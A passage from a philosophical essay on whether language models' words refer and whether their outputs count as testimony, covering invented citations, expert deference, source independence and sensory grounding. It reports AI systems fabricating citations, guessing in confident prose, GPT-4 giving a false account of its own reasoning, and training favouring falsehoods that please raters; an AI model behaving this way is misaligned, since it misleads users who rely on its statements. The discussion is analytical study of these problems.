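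A naive externalist can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. H₂O played a part in the history of our word and XYZ didn't. But our use of the word traces back to oxygen as well, since water contains oxygen and it was there wherever people pointed at water and used the word. The same problem arises if we imagine a first occasion on which somebody named the stuff in a lake.

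Ostertag then tries to repair the theory by supposing that ordinary speakers defer to chemists. A rule that chemists use "water" when H₂O is present would not be enough, because oxygen is present on all the same occasions. A rule that they use the word only for pure samples of H₂O, and never for pure samples of oxygen, would separate the two substances. But chemists don't follow that rule, since they also use the word to ask for drinking water, which isn't pure H₂O. So he restricts the rule to what chemists say in purely scientific communication.

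Ostertag finds two faults in this last version. First, ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right subset of what chemists say, and a naive externalist, who doesn't appeal to speakers' beliefs and abilities, can't explain how they do it. Second, the rule fails even among chemists. Ostertag cites the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg, who observed that a chemist asking for more warm water to heat a reaction wants mostly H₂O with a normal mix of isotopes, but that her colleagues would take the same request differently in a study sensitive to isotopes. If experts don't all use the word in the same way, deferring to them can't give it a single reference.

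The objection is convincing against the view that history alone fixes reference, but it applies equally to human words. The history of the human word "water" involves oxygen just as much, yet people refer to water. So something besides history has picked out the liquid, perhaps the fact that people had a liquid in mind when they pointed at it. A model doesn't have to repeat that step, whatever it was, because it only has to take over a word whose reference people have already settled. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds. Cappelen and Deutsch gave some reason to accept the second with their example of an anarchist who refuses on principle to defer but can still talk about his neighbour's baby.

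Chemists vary in what they count as "water", but the differences seldom affect whether an answer is true. If a model outputs that water boils at 40 °C at sea level, the answer is false by every chemist's use of the word.

### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from ambiguity that a model's outputs don't mean anything. The word "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners, who can see that it is a cricket bat, will naturally interpret her as saying something true. But what she said seems to be false, so her intention must have given the word its meaning. If a model produces the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing determines which of the two meanings "bat" has.

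Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the glasses could belong to either woman, and either could be wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to every word, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages with different rules. Even a word with only one meaning in English therefore needs a speaker who is using it as a word of English. They think it is enough for the speaker to have a concept that corresponds to the word and explains why she said it.

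They give several reasons why models don't have even this much. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens based on which sequences of letters are frequent, and these tokens often aren't units of meaning. The same kind of network can train on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for words. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Because the choice of each token is partly random, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Finally, the vector (list of numbers) that represents "bat" is the same whether the text is about caves or cricket.

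The last of these claims is true only at the start of the process. A language model then adjusts the vector based on the surrounding words, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière describe its representations as conditioned on context. A model continuing a text about cricket is in a different internal state at the word "bat" from one continuing a text about caves, so it often has the information needed to tell the two meanings apart. This doesn't settle whether such a state amounts to an intention, but we can't rule it out by looking only at the initial vector.

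Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede that if Sita merely overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it is, her report takes its meaning from the person she overheard. Externalists could also use this concession to suggest that a model is always in Sita's position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that Sita intends to defer and a model can't. Another difficulty is that Sita repeats one person's remark, whereas a model's sentence usually draws on thousands of texts by people who meant different things, so it isn't obvious whose meaning it would inherit.

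### A function that comes from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the sceptics that a model's words do not refer just because people read meaning into them. They set out conditions under which a model's internal states would be about the world whether or not anyone interpreted them. These conditions do not include sensory contact. A system that links the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog has connected one internal state to another, but that link does not explain what makes the image an image of dogs.

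They illustrate the point with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything its wearer perceives and does from birth. A network trains on the recordings of millions of people and learns to predict the next few seconds. It would connect words to sights, sounds and movements far more richly than a language model does. But its access to the world would be no more direct, because it too would only have learned to continue records that came from other people's contact with things.

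Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition is that an internal state must be causally connected to the thing it represents and so carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A language model is causally connected to dogs through people, who encounter dogs and write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can think and talk about because of what others have told them.

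Smoke doesn't represent fire, however, and one sign of this is that smoke can't be mistaken. So the second condition is a history of selection or learning that has given the state the function of carrying its information. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for doing it. When one of them fires without an edge present, it misrepresents what is there. In pretraining, a model acquires only the function of predicting tokens, and it succeeds when it predicts the next token in the document. Post-training adds the standard that Coelho Mollo and Millière think was missing, because raters judge answers partly by whether they are true, so a false answer counts as a failure. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt containing examples of a factual task can supply such a standard for the length of the conversation.

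By the same reasoning, images alone don't help. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in its training that could give it the function of getting the world right. They conclude that some text-only models are better candidates for reference than some models that process images. They first circulated the paper in April 2023 and have since noted that models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools.

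The account remains controversial. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant here, but holds that the problem is unsolved. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald object that models write apparently meaningful text before they receive any human feedback. It would be odd if the same sentence became meaningful only after post-training.

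Another objection to the appeal to raters is that training will favour any mistake the raters share, so one could just as well say that the model has acquired the function of pleasing them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that developers tell the raters to look for truth, and that a badly made thermometer still has the function of showing the temperature.

But that answer would also mean that a system can have a function and often fail to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it represents the world. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed predator, but their internal states still represent predators. Similarly, a model could meet both conditions and be wrong most of the time.

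### A citation to nothing

Luke at least misdescribes a real person, but the title in an invented citation names nothing. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by Lederman and Mahowald, provides the most useful tools for analyzing such a citation, although it doesn't discuss citations.

Their paper discusses the view that models resemble libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If this is right, a model's text can have only derivative meaning, which comes from the meaning of text that people wrote. For example, the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography refers to the poet because the biographer's word did, and it would do so even if the page had blown into the copier by accident.

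Models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain these, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. From a sentence about Shakespeare's birth it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is new and false, but it has a meaning, because the name inherits its reference from earlier uses and the sentence inherits its structure from the original. Language models do something more complicated. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these models preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text by the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text produces more of it, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Intelligible text can still be false, as in "Shakespeare was born in 2023".

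Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistics. If a community's language had the same sentences as English but quite different meanings, a model trained on its writing would end up with exactly the same parameters as one trained on English. But this argument seems to prove too much, because a photocopier would also make the same marks from that community's books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies of English books normally mean what the originals mean.

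But derivative meaning can't explain every name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, yet nobody in the training text had used it for him. They call this the novel reference problem. The problem is easy to solve if models have intentions, since people introduce new names by intending them for something. They therefore take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions, at least on the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. One could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

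Suppose a model supports a claim about a stroke drug by citing an article from 2019. The cardiologist it names as the author and the journal are both real, but nobody ever wrote an article with that title. The cardiologist's name refers to her because it derives from texts in which people wrote about her, and the journal's name refers to the journal for the same reason. The words in the title have their usual meanings, so a reader can tell what such an article would be about. But the title as a whole is a new name, like "Marion Starlight", and in this case nothing corresponds to Robespierre. Neither an intention nor a camera would help the title refer, because there is no article for the model to mean or to see.

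Suppose the model goes on to say that this article reports a one-third fall in strokes. Is that statement false? Philosophers have a standard pair of answers, which they worked out for sentences about the present king of France. For Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), "the present king of France is bald" claims among other things that there is such a king, so it is false. Russell treated most ordinary names as abbreviated descriptions, and his analysis therefore extends to a citation. Let $A(x)$ mean that $x$ is an article with this author, title, journal and year, and let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ reports a one-third fall in strokes. The model's statement is then

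$$\exists x\,\bigl(A(x)\;\wedge\;\forall y\,(A(y)\rightarrow y=x)\;\wedge\;R(x)\bigr)$$

In words, exactly one article fits the citation, and it reports the fall. Nothing satisfies $A$, so the statement is false.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). Someone who talks about the king of France takes for granted that he exists but doesn't assert it. If there is no king, the speaker says nothing true or false. On this account, the model's statement about its invented article is neither true nor false. Strawson later allowed that some such sentences are plainly false. "The king of France visited the exhibition yesterday" is one example, because the sentence is about the exhibition, which is real.

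A lot therefore depends on the model's exact wording. "She published an article with this title in 2019" is about a real cardiologist, and it is false on both accounts. The answers that three models gave about Adam Kalai's dissertation were also false on both accounts, because the dissertation exists and has a different title. If the model puts the reference in brackets after the claim that the drug prevents strokes, the claim may still be true, and only its support is missing.

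On Strawson's account, a sentence about an invented article states nothing true or false. A model could therefore produce any number of such sentences and still count as truthful by Evans and colleagues' definition. Evaluators should reject this result and count every reference to a nonexistent work as an error, whatever the sentence's truth value.

Garbled citations are harder to classify than pure inventions. Suppose the model gives the title of a real article with one word changed and the wrong year. On Russell's analysis, this is like an invented citation, since no article fits the whole description. On a causal theory, the garbled title plausibly refers to the real article and gets some details wrong, because it derives from citations of that article in the training text. Similarly, people who say that Einstein invented the atomic bomb are referring to Einstein but are wrong about what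 he did. A librarian would probably treat the citation as the causal theory does, find the real article and correct the year.

### Referring to Peano and being wrong

If the externalists are right, Luke refers to Peano even though his message is false. If his teacher corrects him, he will start saying that Gödel proved the theorem, but his word "Peano" will still refer to the same man. Similarly, if developers replaced the false sentence in a model's training text with a true one, the model's answer might change from false to true while all its names kept their reference. Reference therefore wouldn't explain the improvement.

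Suppose instead that Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and the outputs are meaningless. They still describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, and they accept that people can gain knowledge by reading a model's outputs as if a competent speaker had written them. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, a user who reads it in the ordinary way learns something true. So a sceptic and an externalist who checked the same answers would mark mostly the same ones as wrong.

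Luke went wrong because he believed the only sentence he had read about Peano. He could have known exactly whom the name stood for and still been unable to tell whether to trust the sentence.

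## Theories of learning from experts' word

Whether Luke was right to trust his one sentence about Peano is a question about testimony, which philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century. Their theories also apply to which people a language model should follow when it learns from what they have written, and to whether users should believe what the model writes.

### Hume and Reid on trusting a speaker

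Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that people usually remember fairly well, have some inclination to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. He concludes that we should trust witnesses less when they contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they say, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

Trust in a report should fall when the event reported is unlikely. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe travellers' first reports of its effects. Hume thinks the prince reasoned correctly, although the reports were true and would have been a better guide than his own experience. The prince's senses worked well, but contact with the world can mislead someone who has seen only part of it, and he had seen only a hot climate.

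Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before experience. In a chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two complementary natural dispositions. The principle of veracity is an inclination to speak the truth, which he thinks even great liars follow most of the time. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what other people say. Reid argues that if we learned to trust through experience and reasoning, small children would be the most suspicious people and the most experienced adults the most trusting. Instead, children believe everything they are told until they encounter deceit, and experience makes them more careful.

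This shows that trust comes early, but not that it is justified. To justify it, Reid needs the other disposition, because believing people by default is safe only if they mostly tell the truth. A model in pretraining resembles Reid's child in that it learns to continue whatever text it receives, but it has no matching inclination to tell the truth.

### Coady, Fricker and Lackey

Hume's successors, known as reductionists, hold that trust in testimony must rest on other sources of knowledge, namely perception, memory and inference. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that nobody could collect the evidence this requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents the argument, someone who wants to check Alice's word asks Bill, and then has to ask Carly about Bill. The checks either go in a circle or never end. Nobody has the time to confirm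 enough history, medicine and biology in person, either. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concludes that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, much like perception or memory.

Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest reductionism. On her view, a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, but doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. As DuVall (2026) explains in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did, and trusts her if the explanation is that she is sincere and knows the subject. If a friend reports a flying saucer, for example, the hearer considers whether she is joking, mistaken or right. Fricker thinks people who skip this step are gullible, since they could believe an anonymous blogger simply because they know nothing against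 him.

Fricker's critics point out that a traveller can reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel, and that three-year-olds learn from their parents without assessing them. Fricker has considered a compromise in which only adults need positive reasons to trust a speaker. Jennifer Lackey instead sets a condition for each party: the speaker must in fact be reliable, and the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational. Against pure default trust, Lackey gives the example of someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens and reads in it, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to believe or to doubt the report.

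A chatbot's user has more to go on than the finder of the notebook, because millions of people have tried chatbots and researchers have tested them. But the style of a particular answer reveals little about whether it is true. Human witnesses often hesitate when unsure, which Hume counted as a warning sign, but a model tuned to do well on tests may guess in the same confident prose it uses for facts it has learned thoroughly. If users follow Fricker and ask why the model gave this answer, the explanation could be that good sources agree, that a myth is popular, or that guessing scored better than "I don't know". If Lackey is right, even a user with good reasons to trust the model gains no knowledge from it when it is unreliable on the subject.

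### Knowledge that no single person has

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses cases where even experts can't check everything. Hardwig admits that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. He could collect the evidence for some of them but not all, because, as Almassi explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), the world is too large and a person's time and intellect are too limited.

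Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig sees two possible answers to the question of who knows that the result is true. One is that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on others who have it. The other is that the community knows it and no individual member does. He thinks the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that knowing something requires having the evidence.

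Almassi objects that Hardwig's position removes the layperson's reason for trusting the physicists. Hardwig holds that a layperson trusts an expert because the expert has evidence, but he denies that an expert's word is itself evidence for what the expert says. The physicists rely on each other's word too, so if that word isn't evidence, each of them lacks evidence for most of their own paper. The simplest solution is to count testimony as evidence. Hardwig would still be right that no single author could have checked the whole result.

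Groups can also make claims that none of their members believed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission whose report compares population changes in North, Central and South America. Different researchers supplied the different parts of the comparison, and nobody believed the whole of it until the report came out. A statement may therefore still be a source of knowledge even if no individual believes it.

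This supports the deference view, since a model that has examined nothing itself is in some ways like a physicist who relies on 98 colleagues. But Hardwig's communities produce knowledge partly because their members know whom to trust on which questions. The commission's researchers had each checked their part, and the physicists knew who was responsible for which measurement. A model can combine fragments from many writers into a sentence that none of them checked, such as one that credits a real cardiologist with an article she never wrote.

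### Choosing between rival experts

Hardwig called the layperson's trust in experts blind. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman replied in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that laypeople can often do better. He considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and can't assess the subject itself. The novice can still draw on five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
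- whether further experts agree
- credentials and other appraisals by people who can judge expertise
- interests and biases that might distort what an expert says
- each expert's track record.

Novices can sometimes use an expert's track record even in a subject they can't judge, because some expert claims become easy to check later. A novice can't follow the calculation behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but he can see whether the eclipse happens. Here sensory contact helps people find out whom to believe, and a few successful predictions can support trust in many statements about the sky that the novice will never check.

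Most of this evidence is weaker for a chatbot than for a person. A model can answer an objection fluently whether or not its original claim was right. Its "credentials" are mostly test scores. Agreement among several chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text. A model's track record is the most useful evidence if the user checks it on the relevant subject, since success in programming is a poor guide to accuracy on drug trials. DuVall argues that Goldman's criteria work well for people but don't give an accurate picture of language models, and proposes eleven criteria under which a model can, in limited circumstances, count as a credible expert.

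Some philosophers doubt that Goldman's method works well even for people. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices shouldn't try to settle the issue themselves, since they lack the experts' years of training, but it denies that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead to a better-justified judgement. DuVall also discusses a proposal by Finnur Dellsén and Øystein Linnebo, who think the right response depends on why the experts disagree. In some cases a layperson should follow one expert, in others pool the experts' opinions, and in others wait. A chatbot that gives a single confident answer may hide the disagreement, leaving the user unaware that there is a choice to make.

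### Deference as a formula

One can state complete deference to an expert in terms of probability. Let $P$ be a novice's probabilities and $P_E$ the expert's. Then for a claim $A$,

$$P\bigl(A \mid P_E(A)=x\bigr)=x$$

The novice's probability for $A$, given that the expert's is $x$, should be $x$. If a meteorologist puts the chance of rain at 70% and the novice learns nothing else, the novice should put it at 70% too.

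The novice should adopt the forecast's 70% only if he knows nothing else relevant. If he looks out of the window and sees rain, he knows something the forecast left out, and he should no longer say 70%. Linda Zagzebski goes further, holding that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons for or against a claim. Lackey replies with the case of an otherwise reliable pastor who tells a follower that women are inherently inferior to men. If his word replaced all her other reasons, she would be justified in believing him. Lackey holds that expert testimony is a strong reason that one should weigh together with the rest.

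The formula also assumes that the expert deserves deference. One requirement is calibration: of all the things she gives a 70% chance, about 70% turn out to be true. But a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues showed that a well-calibrated model can likewise get many birthdays wrong. And a user who reads only "The drug prevents strokes" doesn't learn what probability, if any, the model gave to that claim, so the user has no $x$ to put into the formula.

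The formula also doesn't determine what the novice should believe after hearing several experts. If two experts each assign a claim a probability of 80%, the formula yields 80% for either one alone. What the novice should believe after hearing both depends on whether the second expert had evidence of her own.

### Three sources or one

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before a source says it is true. The source is right 80% of the time, both when a claim is true and when it is false. It is therefore four times as likely to call the claim true if it is true as if it is false, since $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 1, so the probability is 80%.

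Now suppose three such sources agree and that their errors are independent, so that once the truth is fixed, one source's mistake makes another's no more likely. Each multiplies the odds by 4:

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.2^3}=4^3=64, \qquad P(\text{true})=\frac{64}{65}\approx 98.5\%$$

If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 80%.

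In an intermediate case, the second and third sources each copy the first source half the time and otherwise check for themselves, and the reader can't tell which happened. Each then has a 90% chance of agreeing with the first source if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5.

| What the second and third sources did | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
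|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Copied the first source half the time | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Always copied the first source | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Hume and Reid both understood, without doing the arithmetic, that agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence when they are independent. Reid says that agreement can make testimony irresistible if the witnesses could not have colluded and would be very unlikely to agree otherwise. Hume describes country towns where two young people of equal standing can't meet twice without the whole neighbourhood saying they will marry. Such news spreads quickly because people enjoy passing it on, and sensible people ignore it until they have better evidence. Goldman adds the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

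Text on the internet often works like the town or the guru. Suppose a careful trial, of a kind that is right 95% of the time, finds that a drug doesn't prevent strokes. Eight web pages, of a kind that is right 60% of the time, say that it does. The trial gives odds of 19 to 1 against the claim. If the pages are independent, together they give odds of $1.5^8$, or nearly 26 to 1, in favour, so a reader should side narrowly with the pages. If all eight copied one press release, they count as one source with odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reader should be about 93% confident that the trial is right.

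Pretraining makes no such correction. It rewards a model for predicting the claim on each of the eight pages, even though they share a source. Developers can delete identical pages before training, but that leaves eight differently worded articles based on the same press release. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models favour repeated claims over reliable ones. The same problem affects a user who asks one model the same question three times, or asks three models that learned from the same pages.

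Repetition can still be evidence, though. Suppose a textbook editor repeats 90% of the true findings she comes across but only 30% of the false ones, because she reads the studies first. Although she copies her claims from others, her decision to repeat one multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. Ten textbooks with careful editors are much better evidence than ten copies of a press release, even though none of the editors ran a trial. A model that follows experts well has to distinguish people who checked a claim from people who only passed it on.

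### Whether a model's output is testimony

Some philosophers think that testimony requires a particular relationship between two people. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone that the ice cream shop is open invites him to trust her and gives him a kind of guarantee, which is part of what justifies his belief. A model without intentions can't invite trust or give a guarantee in this way, so on this view it can't testify.

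But people can apparently learn from a statement without such a guarantee. In an example of Lackey's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evelyn overhears the remark about the shop. The speaker didn't know she was there and guaranteed her nothing. If Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does, her belief seems no less justified than his.

The speaker also doesn't have to believe what she says. Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and teaches that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils still seem to gain knowledge from her. If so, lacking beliefs doesn't rule out a language model as a source of knowledge.

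Stella succeeds because she follows the textbook, but a speaker can also be right by luck. In an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Fred, who is normally reliable, invents a story that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day, and Barney happens to have been there. Fred's friend Wilma believes him and has good reasons to, but she doesn't seem to know where Barney was. A model that gives the right birthday could be like Stella, having learned the date from reliable text, or like Fred, having guessed it. A test that marks only the answer can't distinguish the two, but only the first model is likely to be right about the next birthday.

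Even if a language model's text is meaningless, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues, users could learn from it much as they learn from a thermometer reading. People rely on thermometers because they have found them accurate, and they don't think a new instrument deserves trust by default. So if a model is more like an instrument than a witness, Hume's demand for evidence of reliability is appropriate, even if Reid was right that people deserve trust until they give cause for doubt.

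DuVall reaches a similar result by considering reductionism, anti-reductionism and a mixed view. DuVall argues that none of them justifies believing a model merely on its word, but that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions. Although we usually expect more of an expert than of an ordinary speaker, these conclusions are compatible if a model can earn trust through its record on a particular subject but doesn't get the initial trust we give a stranger who offers directions.

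Another question is who answers for a false statement. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a nonexistent case that came from a chatbot. The court could hold the lawyer to account because her profession required her to find the opinion, read it and confirm what it held. It could not discipline the chatbot, which had no law licence to revoke. A genuine citation directs the reader to people who vouch for a claim and can defend or retract it. When the citation is invented, the only person left to vouch for the claim is whoever copied it into the brief.

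### The charge of bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it serves their purpose. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit" describes chatbot output better than "hallucination" does. They call speech soft bullshit if it is produced without concern for the truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about his purpose. They consider ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit, because the program's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They are more cautious about calling it hard bullshit, which depends on whether ChatGPT can have intentions.

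The argument applies to true answers as well as false ones, which is its main strength. A bullshitter who happens to be right, as Fred was, is still bullshitting. The argument also explains why an invented citation can look so much like a real one, because a system that has learned what references look like can produce one without looking for an article.

Sarah Fisher partly disagrees in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). She accepts that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that models with suitable safeguards need not do this, so the charge depends on how a particular system works. Post-training also complicates the claim that chatbots aim only at human-sounding text, because raters reward true answers when they can recognise them. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that raters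 often reward what merely seems true.

A more basic problem is that indifference to the truth doesn't imply unreliability. A printed railway timetable doesn't care about the truth, so the definition of soft bullshit, taken literally, might apply to it. It is still mostly accurate, because the people who compile it care and correct their mistakes. Frankfurt's idea is about a speaker's attitude, so it concerns honesty. To find out whether a chatbot is truthful, one has to look at how its answers depend on the facts, or on people who know them.

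### A standard for statements

Evans and colleagues judge a system's statements rather than its beliefs, so they use AI "lies", in quotation marks, for falsehoods that something in the system's development actively selects for. If raters reward a flattering falsehood and the model learns to repeat it, the falsehood is a "lie" in this sense, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

Evans and colleagues suggest, as a first standard, that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard is lower than perfect truthfulness, and it can rise as systems improve. A model that repeats a well-supported medical finding has not been negligent if a later trial overturns the finding. It has been negligent if it cites an article that doesn't exist when it could have discovered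 this with a quick search. They want institutions to evaluate systems against such standards before and after release. This would make developers accountable, even though nobody can discipline the model itself.

But an evaluator has to decide which statements are false, and it can't repeat every stroke trial any more than a physician can. It therefore has to rely on experts and faces Goldman's problem of choosing between them. The negligence standard makes this easier in one respect, because the evaluator has to judge only whether the available evidence made the statement too likely to be false. The standard doesn't help when people disagree about who counts as an expert.

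Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use a truthfulness standard for censorship and propaganda. A participant in the *AMA on Truthful AI*, a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum, asked whether their proposal might encourage politicians and chief executives to press AI systems to believe or state falsehoods. In another Alignment Forum discussion of the proposal, someone suggested making the standards voluntary and letting people choose between competing evaluators. Another participant feared that this would divide the internet into separate camps, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

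Competition would make it harder for one group to control every evaluator, but it would not ensure that people choose the accurate ones, since they may prefer an evaluator that agrees with what they already believe. If three evaluators all consulted the same panel, their agreement would not mean much. The danger is greatest for politically contested claims and much smaller for citations, because rival evaluators can all check whether a journal published a particular article, even though they may never agree on which economists to trust.

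## Experiments on sensory input and truthfulness

If language models make false statements because they lack senses, the problem should be clearest in what they write about how things look, sound and feel. Rival evaluators who may never agree on which economists to trust can still check these statements, since anyone who can see can check whether a banana is yellow. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people born blind, who learn about colour mostly from what others tell them.

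### Appearance without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" and still suppose that the word described the flower's texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how closely the two groups' piles matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put pigs with flamingos and polar bears with swans, while blind participants formed no such groups.

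Yet colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants described their colour piles in a word or two, and nearly all used the same words, but their labels for shape were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with the sighted most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is black.

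Such inferences can go wrong. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, while more than 95% of the sighted participants said that both have skin. But the blind participants, reasoning from "a shark is a fish", were right more often about sharks. More than half of them (55%) correctly said that sharks have scales, while 75% of the sighted participants, who had seen sharks or pictures of them, answered "skin", probably because the scales are too fine to see.

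Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disputed the explanation in a reply whose title says that sighted people's language is "not helpful" to blind people learning typical animal colours. People may rarely mention a fact even if it is easy to state. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. But if the reply is right, a model trained on text could have the same gap in its knowledge, since writers have little reason to mention what their readers can see.

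Animals may also be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared blind and sighted people's knowledge of animals and of two kinds of object, and found the largest differences for animals. Blind people learn other facts about colour better. The National Eye Institute (2021), reporting on later work by Bedny's group, says that people born blind understand that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why.

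Blind people can still touch, hear and smell, so they have more sources of information than a model trained only on text. To find out how much words alone convey, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not for the rest, such as an instruction manual.

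Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from having more. Estimates correlated at 0.72 among sighted people, 0.59 between blind and sighted people, and 0.50 between GPT-4 and each group. The researchers also compared the differences within pairs of similar objects, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book was given than the manual. On this test, GPT-4's estimates agreed with those of the blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with those of the sighted ones (0.23).

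When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answer about instruction manuals, its reply began "Most I've seen". Sighted participants had also referred to manuals they had seen, but the researchers say the model was trained only on text. The reason it gave was therefore false, though its estimate may have been reasonable. A model makes a similar mistake when it cites a work for a claim it didn't get from that work.

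### How people and models rate words

The most detailed comparison of sensory and non-sensory knowledge uses ratings of about 4,400 words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took two existing sets of ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, and had four models rate the words under the same instructions. The ratings covered 18 aspects of a word's meaning. Seven were not directly about the senses, such as how exciting "flower" is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were sensory, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five were about action with a part of the body, such as the hand or the mouth.

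People don't agree perfectly, so the researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. They counted the model as matching people wherever they found no evidence that it agreed less closely.

| Model | Non-sensory matches (of 7) | Sensory matches (of 6) | Action matches (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
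| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

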